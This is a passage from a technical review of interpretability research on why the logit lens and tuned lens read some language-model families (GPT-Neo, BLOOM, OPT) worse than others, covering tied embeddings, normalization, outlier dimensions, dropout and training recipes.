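| untied input and tied | 0.420 | 0.525 | 0.376 | 0.507 |
| untied input and untied output | 0.440 | 0.574 | 0.456 | 0.518 |

In both pairs, the tied matrix is closer to the untied model's output matrix than to its input matrix. The linear scores are inflated because the map has millions of adjustable parameters. For GPT-Neo and Pythia, which share 36,938 tokens in this analysis, two unrelated matrices would score about $\sqrt{2560/36938} \approx 0.26$. Both of the tied matrix's scores are well above that.

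A second measure, which needs no fitted map, gives a less clear result for GPT-Neo. Lopardo and colleagues found each token's ten nearest neighbours in each matrix and counted how many the matrices shared. In OLMo, the tied matrix shared 73% of its neighbours with the untied output matrix and 50% with the untied input matrix. For the tied Qwen3-4B and the untied Qwen3-8B, the figures were 71% and 37%. GPT-Neo's tied matrix shared only 41% with Pythia's output matrix and 37% with its input matrix. Pythia's own input and output matrices shared 61%, so they resemble each other more than either resembles GPT-Neo's. The other differences between GPT-Neo and Pythia seem to matter more here than tying does.

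Tying the input and output embeddings probably doesn't make the output matrix a worse decoder for the logit lens. A tied matrix is much like an untied output matrix, and tying mostly compromises its use as an input embedding. If tying does harm the lens, it more likely does so by changing what the early layers receive.

### Early layers under the tuned lens

Lopardo and colleagues next tested whether tying makes early layers easier to decode, as the dictionary argument predicts. They trained a tuned lens on each model and measured the remaining KL divergence from the model's output. In all three pairs, the tied model had a higher divergence at the input and in the early layers.

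| Pair | Tied, at the input | Untied, at the input | Deeper layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B, two runs | 9.2 bits | 7.0 bits | the gap gradually narrows |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B and Pythia 2.8B | about 17 bits | about 7 bits | the gap grows to 15 bits, then the curves start to meet around layer 10 |
| Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B | about 25 bits | about 12 bits | the curves start to meet around layer 10 |

They conclude that the first layer of a tied model is at a disadvantage because it has to work with embeddings optimized for output. They acknowledge that later layers may compensate, so the higher divergence doesn't necessarily harm the model.

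The two largest values, 17 bits for GPT-Neo and 25 bits for Qwen3, are probably so high because the tuned lenses for these tied models had not finished training. A fully trained tuned lens should easily beat a uniform decoder, which gives every token the same probability, because the lens can ignore the layer and predict common words. Both of these lenses do worse than a uniform decoder. With GPT-Neo's 50,257 tokens, a uniform decoder's KL divergence can't exceed $\log_2 50257 \approx 15.6$ bits. It could reach 25 bits only with a vocabulary of more than 33 million tokens, far more than Qwen3 has.

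Unfinished training of the tuned lenses could explain part of the gap. Belrose and colleagues start each tuned lens as an exact copy of the logit lens. If Lopardo and colleagues did the same, the lens for a tied model started by giving high probability to the input token or, in a model with GPT-Neo's offset, to a token with an unusually long vector. The lens for an untied model would have started closer to a uniform guess, which has a much smaller error in bits than a confident wrong prediction. After the same number of training steps, the tied model's lens could still have a larger error even if the model's early layers held just as much information. The OLMo gap of 2.2 bits is less suspect because both values are below the uniform limit, but unfinished training could have contributed to it too.

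Tying the input and output embeddings did not make early layers easier to decode in any of the three model pairs, which counts against the strong form of the hypothesis. But these results don't show how the logit lens performs on the same models. Lopardo and colleagues chose the tuned lens instead, because the logit lens assumes that all layers share the final layer's basis.

The curves also show that an early penalty could explain at most part of GPT-Neo's failure. GPT-Neo's tuned lens curve starts to meet Pythia's around layer 10, but in Belrose and colleagues' example the extended logit lens gave nothing interpretable before layer 21. Between those layers, an affine map can recover about as much from GPT-Neo as from Pythia, but the fixed decoder still fails.

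### Do output gradients shape the tied matrix?

During training, a tied matrix receives gradients (adjustments that would lower the loss) from its use as an embedding and from its use as a decoder. Lopardo and colleagues think the decoder's gradients dominate early in training and make the matrix resemble an output matrix.

They first looked at untied models, where the input and output embedding matrices change independently. After 20,000 training steps, the untied OLMo-1B's output vectors had an average cosine similarity of about 0.56 to their starting values, compared with 0.87 for the input vectors. They then trained a tied OLMo-1B from scratch and measured the gradients from the input and output sides separately. Over the first 1,000 steps, about 70% of the total gradient size came from the output side.

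To test whether this imbalance causes the resemblance, they trained the tied model again with the input gradients multiplied by five. After 10,000 steps, or 20 billion tokens, they compared both versions with the untied OLMo-1B at the same step.

| Tied model | Similarity to untied input | Similarity to untied output |
|---|---|---|
| normal training | 0.216 | 0.384 |
| input gradients × 5 | 0.222 | 0.369 |

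Both numbers moved only slightly in the predicted direction. If the input side normally provides 30% of the gradient size and the output side 70%, multiplying the input side by five makes the ratio 150 to 70, so the input gradients should dominate. Yet the matrix still resembled the output matrix far more. Gradient size therefore seems to explain only a small part of the resemblance. Lopardo and colleagues ran each setting once, so they couldn't estimate how much the similarities vary between random seeds.

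The rebalanced model was no better overall. Its perplexity on a Wikipedia test set rose slightly, from 35.7 to 36.6, and its results on other benchmarks were mixed.

### Tied and untied models within one family

Comparing models within one family avoids some of the other differences between GPT-Neo and Pythia. *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* (2025) notes that Llama 3.2 1B and 3B share input and output embeddings, while Llama 3.1 8B does not. The evidence here on these models concerns their embeddings and includes no logit lens comparison between them.

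Guha measured the cosine similarity between all pairs of input embeddings in dozens of models, then took the mean plus two standard deviations. A high value means many unrelated tokens have similar vectors, often because the embeddings share a common component like GPT-Neo's offset. Nearly all models with a value above 0.2 had tied input and output embeddings.

| Family | Tied models | Untied models |
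|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 and 3.1 | 0.28 (1B), 0.29 (3B) | 0.06 (8B), 0.04 (70B), 0.05 (405B) |
| Qwen 3 | 0.25 (0.6B), 0.21 (4B) | 0.06 (8B), 0.07 (32B) |
| Gemma 2 | 0.35 (2B), 0.40 (9B), 0.09 (27B) | none |
| Gemma 3 | 0.42 (270M), 0.20 (1B), 0.09 (12B), 0.07 (27B) | none |

In the Llama and Qwen rows, the values differ strongly between tied and untied models, but the tied models are also the smaller ones. Gemma is tied at every size, and its values still fall sharply in the largest models. The drop from Llama 3.2 to Llama 3.1 could therefore come partly or wholly from size.

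Tying the embeddings could plausibly encourage them to share a component. If every output vector contains the same extra vector, every logit changes by the same amount and the softmax cancels the change. Using the embeddings as output vectors therefore does little to discourage this offset, and a tied model also feeds it into the first layer. This could explain GPT-Neo's offset. But GPT-2 small's embeddings are also similar enough to exceed Guha's threshold of 0.2, and the lens reads that model well.

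Isolating the effect of tying would take two models that differ in nothing else, and such pairs are practical to train at small sizes. *Leviathan* (2026) compares tied and untied models at the 400-million-parameter scale. Their final validation losses are almost the same, at 2.784 for the tied model and 2.801 for the untied one, even though the untied model's second matrix gives it 50% more parameters. With models this close in quality, a large difference between their logit lens readings would be hard to attribute to one model predicting text better than the other. The comparison would still need several random seeds of each model, because lens readings vary so much between Pythia models that share the same design.

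## Does normalization explain the differences?

All six families normalize their vectors, and the logit lens applies the model's final normalization to the outputs of earlier layers, which that normalization never processed in training. This can distort a reading in several ways, but on the available evidence, none of these distortions separates the families that the lens reads from those it doesn't.

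### Where the model normalizes

In a pre-LN model, setting the later updates to zero leaves a single normalization, the final one. In a post-LN model it leaves a whole series, because every later sub-layer still normalizes the vector even if it adds nothing:

$$\text{Norm}_n(\cdots\text{Norm}_2(\text{Norm}_1(h_\ell)))\,W_U$$

Each normalization has its own learned scale, and the scales multiply. A post-LN model with 24 layers has 48 normalizations. If each one multiplies one coordinate by 0.95 and another by 1, then after all 48 the first coordinate has shrunk to about 9% of its original size relative to the second. On a post-LN model, a lens that skips these normalizations therefore omits their combined rescaling as well as the later layers' updates.

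OPT 350M is post-LN, which is a good reason to leave it out of a comparison, as Belrose and colleagues did. But layer norm placement can't explain why the lens fails on GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT 125M, because they are pre-LN, like GPT-2, Pythia and Llama.

BLOOM's additional LayerNorm after the embedding could plausibly contribute to its tendency to return the input token. Pre-LN sub-layers read a normalized copy of the residual stream, so a longer input vector doesn't lead to larger updates and is harder for them to outweigh. Suppose a token's embedding has 1,024 entries of about 0.02 each, for a length of 0.64. A LayerNorm with a learned scale of 1 stretches it to a length of 32. An update of length 1 at right angles to the vector would turn the short version by 57° but the long one by less than 2°.

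Training can change both the learned scale and the size of the updates, so this may not happen in BLOOM. Belrose and colleagues decoded BLOOM 560M only with the additional LayerNorm in place, so their results cannot isolate its effect. The logit lens also returns the input token for OPT 125M, which has no such LayerNorm, so the failure doesn't require one. Training two small models that differ only in this normalization would show whether it makes the problem worse.

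### The final shift and token frequency

When the logit lens applies LayerNorm, with its learned scale $g$ and shift $c$, the shift becomes a separate term:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \left(g \odot \frac{h_\ell-\mu}{\sigma}\right)W_U + c\,W_U$$

The last term doesn't contain $h_\ell$, so it gives each vocabulary token a score that is the same for every text and at every layer. Llama has no such term because its RMSNorm has no shift.

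In GPT-2, the fixed scores favour common words. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, compared these scores with word frequencies in an open reproduction of GPT-2's training data and found a rank correlation of 0.78 for GPT-2 small. They then removed the shift, averaged the model's predictions over 5,000 sequences, and measured the KL divergence between this average and the word frequencies. They also measured the change in perplexity.

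| GPT-2 model | Divergence, with shift | Divergence, without | Perplexity, with shift | Perplexity, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| small | 0.14 | 0.83 | 19.4 | 65.9 |
| medium | 0.14 | 0.34 | 14.6 | 21.3 |
| large | 0.14 | 0.17 | 12.7 | 13.6 |
| XL | 0.14 | 0.17 | 11.4 | 12.1 |

GPT-2 small relies heavily on the shift to get word frequencies right. The two largest models barely need it.

A 2026 forum experiment measured how much the shift affects logit lens readings of GPT-2 small. The fixed scores correlated at 0.656 with the logarithm of token frequency in a sample of 300,000 tokens. Across 60 prompts, the token that the model finally ranks first had a median rank of 43 at layer 0, which changed to 910 when the fixed scores were subtracted.

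Part of GPT-2 small's early readability by rank is just token frequency. Much of its rank of 43 out of 50,257 at the earliest layer comes from scores that the lens would give to any text. Without this shift in scores, the rank is 910, which is still within the top 2% of the vocabulary, so the shift isn't the whole explanation. The rest may not be a real prediction either, because the layer's vector may also favour common tokens.

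The experiment may also exaggerate the shift's share. The shift helps determine the full model's top tokens, so subtracting the fixed scores would probably move those tokens down the ranking even at the last layer. The large rise in GPT-2 small's perplexity suggests this effect is substantial. A fairer test would compare the rank of 910 with the rank at the last layer after the same subtraction.

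The main evidence that the lens reads GPT-2 comes from the largest GPT-2 model, and the shift matters much less for this evidence. The plots by nostalgebraist left out the shift, and Halawi and colleagues' calibration cancels any constant preference for one label, so the information in these readings must come from the residual stream.

The shift doesn't separate the families either, because GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT have one, as do GPT-2 and Pythia. Having a shift also doesn't ensure that an uninformative layer decodes to common words. Gupta and colleagues found that the logit lens gives common tokens far too little probability in the early layers of Pythia 6.9B.

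The shift also can't by itself make an early reading differ from the model's output, because it adds the same scores at the last layer. It could do so together with a constant part of the last layer's vectors. Suppose those vectors always add 3 to the logit of "the" and the shift subtracts 3, so the two cancel. An earlier layer without the constant part would give "the" a logit 3 too low in every text, making its odds about 20 times too low. This could partly explain GPT-Neo's lens bias. Multiplying GPT-Neo's shift by its unembedding matrix would show which tokens' logits the shift raises, without running the model on any text.

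Llama's lack of a shift may help explain why the first half of Llama 2 decodes to a nearly uniform distribution. Llama's decoder has no fixed scores to push the result towards common words when a layer's vector contains little information about the next token. This is an inference, and testing it would require comparing models that differ only in whether they have a shift.

### How normalization changes confidence

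The final normalization divides every vector by its size, so a model can make its predictions less confident by lengthening the vector in a direction that the unembedding matrix ignores. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports neurons that do this, called entropy neurons, in the last layer of several models. In GPT-2 small, these neurons write almost entirely to about a dozen of the 768 directions in the residual stream, and those dozen have hardly any direct effect on the logits.

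In the earlier softmax example, three tokens had logits of 3, 1 and 0 and probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If entropy neurons double the length of the vector without adding to any logit, the normalization halves the logits to 1.5, 0.5 and 0 (if we ignore the shift). The probabilities become 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14, which keeps the ranking but lowers the model's confidence in the top token.

The logit lens leaves out the last layer's neurons when it decodes an earlier layer. When entropy neurons are active, it therefore omits a correction that would have lowered its confidence. This correction can be large. Stolfo and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on sequences of 100 tokens repeated once. During the repetition, they kept one entropy neuron from rising above its average activation on the first pass, and the entropy of the model's output fell by up to 70%.

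Leaving out an entropy neuron hardly changes which token the lens ranks first, but it can raise lens perplexity and the KL divergence from the final output. A lens can therefore have the right top token and still score badly on both measures.

In GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, Stolfo and colleagues also found last-layer neurons that raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. The fixed shift is therefore only one way these models adjust for token frequency, and the logit lens misses the part that the last layer adds.

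Entropy neurons are unlikely to explain why the lens fails on a whole family, because Stolfo and colleagues found them in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 7B, all of which the lens can read. GPT-Neo would need much stronger entropy neurons for them to explain the lens's failure there, and even those would mainly change the confidence of the decodings rather than turn sensible top guesses into unrelated tokens.

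### Outlier dimensions

Outlier dimensions are a more plausible explanation because they can change the lens's top prediction as well as its confidence. But they also occur in all three families that the lens can read.

In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured the cosine similarity of 500,000 random pairs of token vectors at each layer of GPT-2 small. They then removed the coordinates that contributed most to the similarities and checked how much of the original variation the remaining coordinates could explain.

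| Layer of GPT-2 small | One coordinate removed | Three removed |
|---|---|---|
| embedding | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| 11 | 96.7% | 35.2% |
| 12, the last | 81.9% | 23.2% |

In GPT-2 small, three of the 768 coordinates account for most of the variation in similarity at the last layer, while no coordinate matters much at the embedding layer. The model therefore has the mismatch described earlier, with outliers at the last layer that the first layers lack, yet the lens reads GPT-2 reasonably well.

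A second experiment by Timkey and van Schijndel suggests why. They set individual coordinates to zero in the last four layers and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The coordinates that dominated the similarities were not the ones that affected the predictions most. If the decoder gives an outlier little weight, removing it will have little direct effect on the logits.

However, the experiment did not remove all of the outlier's effect. Timkey and van Schijndel removed a coordinate by setting its learned scale and shift in LayerNorm to zero. LayerNorm applies these after dividing by the standard deviation, so the outlier still shrank all the other coordinates. The result shows that the model makes little direct use of the outliers, but it does not show that their effect on the other coordinates is harmless.

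*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports extremely large individual activations in Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, as well as in Phi-2, Mistral, MPT and Falcon. In Llama 2 70B, they appear at tokens such as "0" and "2". Outliers tied to particular tokens should mainly distort the decodings at those positions, so they would poorly explain why a layer decodes badly everywhere.

The existence of outliers isn't enough to explain the failures, but outliers could still explain them if they change more between layers in GPT-Neo, BLOOM or small OPT models than in readable models, or if the decoders of these models give them more weight. To test this, one could remove the same number of outlier coordinates from a readable model and an unreadable one before decoding, and check whether only the unreadable model improves.

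### Drift in Pythia 12B

Belrose and colleagues examined outliers and representational drift together in Pythia 12B. For each layer, they computed the covariance matrix of the residual stream, which shows how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. They then compared every pair of layers by the cosine similarity of their matrices.

Two outlier dimensions appear at layer 4 and dominate the comparison. If one coordinate has a variance of 10,000 and 5,000 others have a variance of 1, the outlier contributes $10{,}000^2$ to the squared size of the covariance matrix, and the others contribute 5,000 in total. So two layers that share the outlier will look almost identical even if everything else differs.

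With the two dimensions removed, the similarity between layers fell smoothly as the distance between them grew. The covariance also often changed sharply at the final layer. Both patterns make it harder for a fixed decoder to work at every layer.

As with the rotations in *SliceGPT*, a change in covariance is only weak evidence that the decoder will misread a layer. Belrose and colleagues also tested decoding directly. They applied the tuned lens's affine map for one layer to another layer and measured the increase in loss, which they call the transfer penalty. Penalties were low between nearby layers, and their rank correlation with covariance similarity was −0.78, so maps tended to transfer worse between layers with less similar covariances.

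The correlation is strong, but the distance between layers could account for much of it. Layers that are further apart have less similar covariances and more computation between them, and that extra computation could raise the penalty on its own. Comparing only pairs of layers that are the same distance apart would show whether covariance matters independently.

The penalty was also larger when a map trained on a layer with the outliers was used on a layer without them than the other way around. If the last layer still has the outliers, the logit lens resembles this worse case, because it applies a decoder fitted to outliers to the first few layers, which lack them. This could make those layers of Pythia 12B particularly hard to read, although the penalties were measured with tuned lenses, not the logit lens.

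The logit lens gives readable results on Pythia, so this amount of drift doesn't make a model unreadable. To explain GPT-Neo's failure, the drift there would have to be larger or point in more harmful directions. The Pythia 12B measurement provides a baseline for comparison but doesn't show whether either is true of GPT-Neo.

### Leaving the normalization out or applying it twice

Some differences between published readings could come from the software. *LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for the logit lens and the tuned lens that both multiply the vector by the unembedding matrix without normalizing it first. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) corrects the opposite mistake in its first version, which applied the final normalization twice at the last layer.

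A two-coordinate model shows what each mistake does. Token A's logit is the first coordinate and token B's is the second. The model uses RMSNorm, with learned scales of 1.5 for the first coordinate and 1 for the second.

| Final normalization | Logits for A and B from (1, 2) | Top guess from (1, 2) | Top guess from (10, 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| left out | 1, 2 | B, probability 0.73 | B, probability above 0.999 |
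| applied once | 0.95, 1.26 | B, probability 0.58 | B, probability 0.58 |
| applied twice | 1.27, 1.13 | A, probability 0.54 | A, probability 0.54 |

Without normalization, the lens's confidence depends on the length of the residual stream vector. If that vector grows from layer to layer, the predictions will look more confident even when its direction stays the same. Leaving out the learned scale can also change the ranking of the predictions. Applying the normalization twice multiplies by the learned scale twice. In an example where the scale weights the first coordinate 1.5 times as much as the second, this raises the relative weight to 2.25 and changes the top guess.

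Liu and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a model's answer to a factual question is correct, using logit lens features such as the entropy of each layer's decoding and the rank of the output token. On one set of trivia questions, it was 73 to 78% accurate across six Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. The classifier may work with or without normalization, since it can learn how the features relate to correct answers in either case. But entropies calculated without normalization are not comparable with those from other papers, such as the 14 bits that Wendler and colleagues found in Llama 2.

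Rana's mistake affected a layer that was important to the paper's question of why Qwen2.5-7B often uses a word after being told to avoid it. In the corrected results, the model's successes and failures at avoiding the word diverge in layers 22 to 27, and layer 27 is the last. An error there could be mistaken for a late change in the model's prediction. The error is also easy to make if the software returns the last vector already normalized but the earlier ones unnormalized.

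Implementation mistakes probably don't explain the differences between families. Belrose and colleagues used the same formula for GPT-2, Pythia and OPT, and the lens still returned the input on OPT 125M. The lens failed on GPT-Neo in both nostalgebraist's notebook and Belrose and colleagues' paper.

Rana now checks that the lens reproduces the model's output at the last layer for every prompt. This catches a lens that normalizes the last vector a second time, but it can miss one that never normalizes. If the software returns the last vector already normalized, such a lens will pass the check and still decode every earlier layer incorrectly. Multiplying an earlier layer's vector by ten before decoding would expose this error, because the output of a correct lens should barely change.

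## Does training data or recipe explain the differences?

Training data alone doesn't explain the differences between the families, and neither does dropout or weight decay. But the training recipe can have a very large effect on how well the logit lens works. Researchers have made the middle layers of Llama models readable by continuing their training with a different loss.

### Families that share their data

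EleutherAI trained both GPT-Neo and Pythia on the Pile, yet the logit lens reads Pythia and fails on GPT-Neo, so training on the Pile is not enough to make a model unreadable. GPT-Neo's tokenizer isn't enough either, because GPT-2 uses the same one and the lens reads GPT-2.

The corpus could still matter in combination with another factor, such as tied embeddings, which GPT-Neo has and Pythia lacks. Training GPT-2's exact architecture on the Pile would test this.

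BLOOM's training data differs most from that of the other families because it is multilingual, which is why BLOOM needs a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens. A large vocabulary could plausibly make a fixed decoder more fragile, since more token vectors have to fit into the same space. BLOOM 560M has about 245 tokens for each dimension of its residual stream, compared with 65 in GPT-2 small.

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) give some indirect evidence in *SOLO* that this ratio matters. They trained networks whose intermediate layers made predictions through extra output matrices, either learned or fixed at random. In language models with 26 to 85 tokens per dimension, the random matrices raised perplexity by up to 33%, but in image classifiers with fewer classes than dimensions, they barely hurt performance. The arrangement of the output vectors therefore seems to matter more when the vocabulary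 is large relative to the model's width.

But OPT 125M has the same ratio as GPT-2 small and was trained on mostly English data, and the lens still often returns the input token. So the failure can occur without a large vocabulary or multilingual text. Either could make it worse in BLOOM, but no published comparison isolates their effects.

### Dropout

In the 2022 forum thread, Arora conjectured that GPT-Neo is unusual because EleutherAI trained it without dropout, but did not explain how this would affect the logit lens. Dropout discourages a network from relying too heavily on any one part, so it might keep a model from relying on its last layer alone to convert hidden states into the decoder's format.

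The other families' settings don't support the conjecture. The values below come from the models' public configuration files, which may not always match the training settings. *LayerSkip* (Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) notes that the original Llama paper does not mention dropout.

| Family | Dropout | Typical logit lens result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.1 | readable from about the middle |
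| OPT | 0.1 | often the input token (125M) |
| GPT-Neo | 0 | unrelated tokens at most layers |
| BLOOM | 0 | often the input token (560M) |
| Pythia | 0 | readable, but quality varies |
| Llama | none mentioned | readable in the second half |

The lens reads Pythia, which has no dropout, so a lack of dropout can't by itself cause GPT-Neo's failure. It reads OPT 125M badly even though that model has dropout, so dropout doesn't guarantee readability. Dropout may still matter, but only in some architectures, since GPT-2 and GPT-Neo differ in their dropout setting.

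The thread's participants also expected dropout to produce backup heads, attention heads that compensate when another head stops working. One of them later tested this on GPT-Neo with repeated random tokens. Removing any of three heads in layer 6 lowered the loss, but once a fourth head was missing, removing those three raised it. His impression was that models trained without dropout still compensate, but less, so even the effect participants thought most likely seems to be a matter of degree.

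### Weight decay

The published settings don't show that models trained with more weight decay are easier to read, though they should be if weight decay keeps the changes between layers small, as nostalgebraist argued. OPT, BLOOM and the first two versions of Llama all used 0.1, but the lens reads Llama's later layers and often returns the input for BLOOM 560M and OPT 125M. OpenAI did not publish a value for GPT-2.

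The same weight decay setting can have different effects in different models. These models use the AdamW optimizer, which at each step shrinks the weights by a fraction equal to the weight decay times the learning rate. Learning rates and the number of steps vary between models, so the total shrinkage varies too. The comparison rules out the setting itself as the explanation for these three families, but weight decay may still help. Testing that would require training models with several values of weight decay and everything else fixed.

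### Size and chance

The logit lens's perplexity varies between Pythia models that share a design and data, and part of this variation could be due to chance. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released the models needed to test this. They trained Pythia nine more times at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, which makes ten runs per size including the originals. The runs share hyperparameters and data but differ in their random starting weights and in the order and grouping of the training text.

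PolyPythias compares 50 Pythia training runs across several model sizes and random seeds, but it does not measure lens quality. Models of the same size had similar accuracy whatever their seed, although they often chose different answers to individual questions. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of runs scored about 0.5 by the end of training. Two of the runs were outliers, both with 410 million parameters and sudden spikes in training loss.

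van der Wal and colleagues also trained classifiers to recover linguistic information, such as parts of speech, from the models' internal vectors. The results were similar across seeds, but this says little about the logit lens. Each classifier was fitted to its own model and used a learned mixture of all the layers, so it could succeed whatever basis the layers used. A fixed decoder can't adapt in this way.

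Chance is unlikely to explain the bad results for GPT-Neo, because they appear at several sizes and each size is a separate training run. Chance is harder to rule out for BLOOM and OPT, because the lens has been reported to return the input for only one model in each family. Another training run of OPT 125M might behave differently.

Applying the logit lens and the tuned lens to the last checkpoint of all 50 runs would show how much readability varies by chance. If ten runs of the same size differ as much as models of different sizes do, chance alone could explain the spread that Belrose and colleagues found in Pythia. Researchers could repeat the test on GPT-2, for which van der Wal and colleagues list ten existing runs at two sizes.

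### Training the middle layers to be readable

Elhoushi and colleagues wanted language models to run faster by stopping at an earlier layer when the later ones aren't needed. This requires the final decoder to work on earlier layers, so they added an early-exit loss to the usual loss at the last layer. The early-exit loss in effect applies the logit lens to intermediate layers during training and penalizes bad predictions of the next token.

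They combined this with layer dropout, which randomly skips whole layers during training, and skips later layers more often. They then continued training four existing Llama models. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text before and after this training.

| Model | Middle layer, before | Middle layer, after | Last layer, before | Last layer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1,900 | 8.12 | 4.32 | 4.30 |
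| Llama 2 13B | 507 | 10.5 | 3.97 | 3.98 |
| Llama 3 8B | 110,000 | 12.2 | 5.63 | 5.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 218,000 | 22.1 | 8.52 | 8.38 |

Even with the same architecture, the lens can therefore read a middle layer well or barely at all. Before the extra training, its predictions from the middle layer of Llama 3 8B were hardly better than a uniform guess over the model's 128,256 tokens, and those from the middle layer of Llama 3.2 1B were worse than a uniform guess.

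The change made Llama 3 8B worse in ways that final perplexity doesn't show. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 66.5% to 60.5%, and its score on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell from 54.2% to 45.0%.

These results also don't show that the middle layers already held good predictions in a form the logit lens couldn't read. The early-exit loss rewards a model for making its prediction in earlier layers, so training may have moved computation into those layers as well as aligning them with the decoder. Applying the tuned lens before and after this training would help separate the two effects.

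### Do longer training runs make the lens worse?

Elhoushi and colleagues also trained a Llama-style model with 1.5 billion parameters from scratch, on about 26, 52 and 105 billion tokens. With more tokens, the last layer's perplexity fell, but the middle layer's rose sharply. The early-exit loss prevented this rise, and layer dropout reduced it.

They suggest that this explains why Llama 3's middle layers have much higher perplexity than Llama 2's, since by their count Llama 3 was trained on 8 trillion tokens and Llama 2 on 2 trillion. This is plausible, but Llama 3 also has a vocabulary four times as large. The experiment has a confound too, because every run had 50,000 steps and the runs with more tokens used larger batches. The rise could therefore come from batch size as well as from the amount of text.

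The PolyPythias runs could distinguish these explanations, because each has 154 checkpoints and a constant batch size. If the logit lens gets worse over a run while the tuned lens does not, longer training makes the layers' representations drift away from the form the decoder reads.

The amount of training can't explain the differences between all six families, though. Llama 2 was trained on nearly seven times as many tokens as Pythia and about five times as many as GPT-Neo 2.7B, yet the lens still reads its later layers.

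The benefit of layer dropout also doesn't support the conjecture about ordinary dropout. When training skips a layer, the next layer has to work with an earlier layer's output, which encourages the layers to share a basis. Ordinary dropout removes individual values but never skips a layer.

### Changing only the output matrix

Yin and colleagues come closest to isolating one cause. In ordinary training, an error signal travels from the final prediction back through every layer. They divided models into modules and blocked this signal between modules, mainly to save memory. Each module learned to predict the next token through a small auxiliary network and an output matrix. In one version, each module learned its own matrix. In another, called SOLO, all the modules used a copy of the last module's matrix, which only the final loss could change.

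They then removed the auxiliary networks and decoded each module's output directly with the model's final output matrix, much as the logit lens does. The test used models with 40 million parameters and three random seeds. They compared these modules' top guesses with the logit lens's top guesses at the same depth in an ordinarily trained model. With the shared matrix, 60 to 75% of the guesses matched from the first module onwards. With separate matrices, only 10 to 25% matched until the last module.

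The architecture and corpus were the same, so the difference came from the training method. The shared matrix produced readings like an ordinary model's, and separate matrices did not. However, the readings were compared with another lens reading rather than the model's final output, so the comparison doesn't show how accurate either set was.

Sharing an output matrix did not always raise agreement. When Yin and colleagues gave all the modules a frozen output matrix from an ordinarily trained model, agreement stayed as low as with separate matrices, but a frozen matrix from a trained SOLO model produced high agreement. They conclude that the matrix has to be learned together with modules of this kind.

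In another experiment, Yin and colleagues forced layers to use different bases by rotating the shared matrix by a different random amount for each module. Perplexity rose from 76.2 to 89.4, or from 70.1 to 77.4 when the auxiliary networks had two transformer blocks to help them translate. This supports nostalgebraist's argument that residual connections encourage a shared basis, although the experiment used only one small model.

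*LayerSkip* and *SOLO* show that a training recipe can create or destroy readability. But an early-exit loss or a separate output matrix per module can't have caused the differences among the six families, because their developers trained them with the usual loss at the last layer.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

GPT-2 and GPT-Neo are the best starting point because they differ in few known ways. A researcher could train a 125-million-parameter model with GPT-2's settings, then train versions that each adopt one feature of GPT-Neo's training or design: the Pile as the corpus, no dropout, local attention in alternate layers, or its optimizer settings. Everything else, including the amount of text, would stay fixed.

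Changing one setting at a time can miss causes that work only in combination. If training on the Pile makes a model unreadable only when dropout is also removed, making either change alone to GPT-2's settings will have no effect. The researcher should also start from GPT-Neo's settings and switch them back to GPT-2's one at a time. In this example, restoring either dropout or GPT-2's corpus would make the model readable again.

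With five seeds per version, the experiment would take 50 runs, as many as PolyPythias contains. Five seeds would be enough to detect only fairly large effects. The difference between two averages would have a standard error of about 0.63 times the standard deviation across seeds, so a setting would need to shift readability by about 1.3 standard deviations to be detectable. The gap between GPT-2 and GPT-Neo looks much larger than that, but nobody has measured the standard deviation.

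Each run would need both lenses, evaluated on the same text by their KL divergence from the model's own output. Comparing them would help distinguish a poor match with the decoder from a prediction that the model computes in later layers. If the runs also recorded how often the top guess is the input token, the same design could test the effects of BLOOM's vocabulary and its extra LayerNorm.

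## What do the differences mean for using one fixed decoder?

The choice of decoder can determine what a study concludes about a model. A logit lens result from one model family is therefore weak evidence about another until someone has checked that the lens works on both. Trained corrections such as the tuned lens reduce this problem, but they can introduce their own errors. The newer J-lens has had little independent testing.

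### Conclusions that change with the decoder

Halawi and colleagues' study of wrongly labelled examples covered only models that the logit lens can read. If other models handled wrong labels differently, the study would have missed it. Belrose and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the experiment on BLOOM and GPT-Neo with the tuned lens, and they found a similar pattern. A researcher using only the logit lens could have mistaken its bad readings for evidence that wrong labels affect these models differently.

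In Pythia 12B, the choice of lens reversed the correlation between prediction depth and learning time on QQP and QNLI. Each of these tasks uses the same two labels for every question, as do RTE and SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive. MNLI uses three labels throughout. In the other six tasks, the possible answers differ from question to question. On average, the two lenses' correlations differ by 0.39 in the five tasks with fixed labels, but only 0.07 in the other six.

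Lens bias could explain this pattern. Suppose the lens gives "yes" an extra 2 logits at every layer before 30. On an easy question, the model might settle on "no" by layer 5, with a lead of 1 logit. The lens ranks "yes" first until layer 30, so the measured depth is 30. On a hard question, "no" might lead by 1 logit until layer 25, when the model settles on "yes". The lens ranks "yes" first from the start, so the measured depth is 0, and the hard question looks easier than the easy one. When the answers vary between questions, the bias favors the right answer on some and the wrong answer on others. This adds noise but is less likely to reverse the trend.

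This explanation is an inference from eleven tasks, and MNLI doesn't fit it well because its two correlations differ by only 0.04. Subtracting each label's median score at each layer, much as Halawi and colleagues did, would test the explanation.

Some questions can be answered without a lens. For example, Belrose and colleagues also detected prompt injections by measuring how far a middle layer's vector lay from the vectors of normal prompts, adjusting for how much each direction usually varies. This method scored a perfect 1.00 on six of nine tasks, and the tuned lens beat it only on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions.

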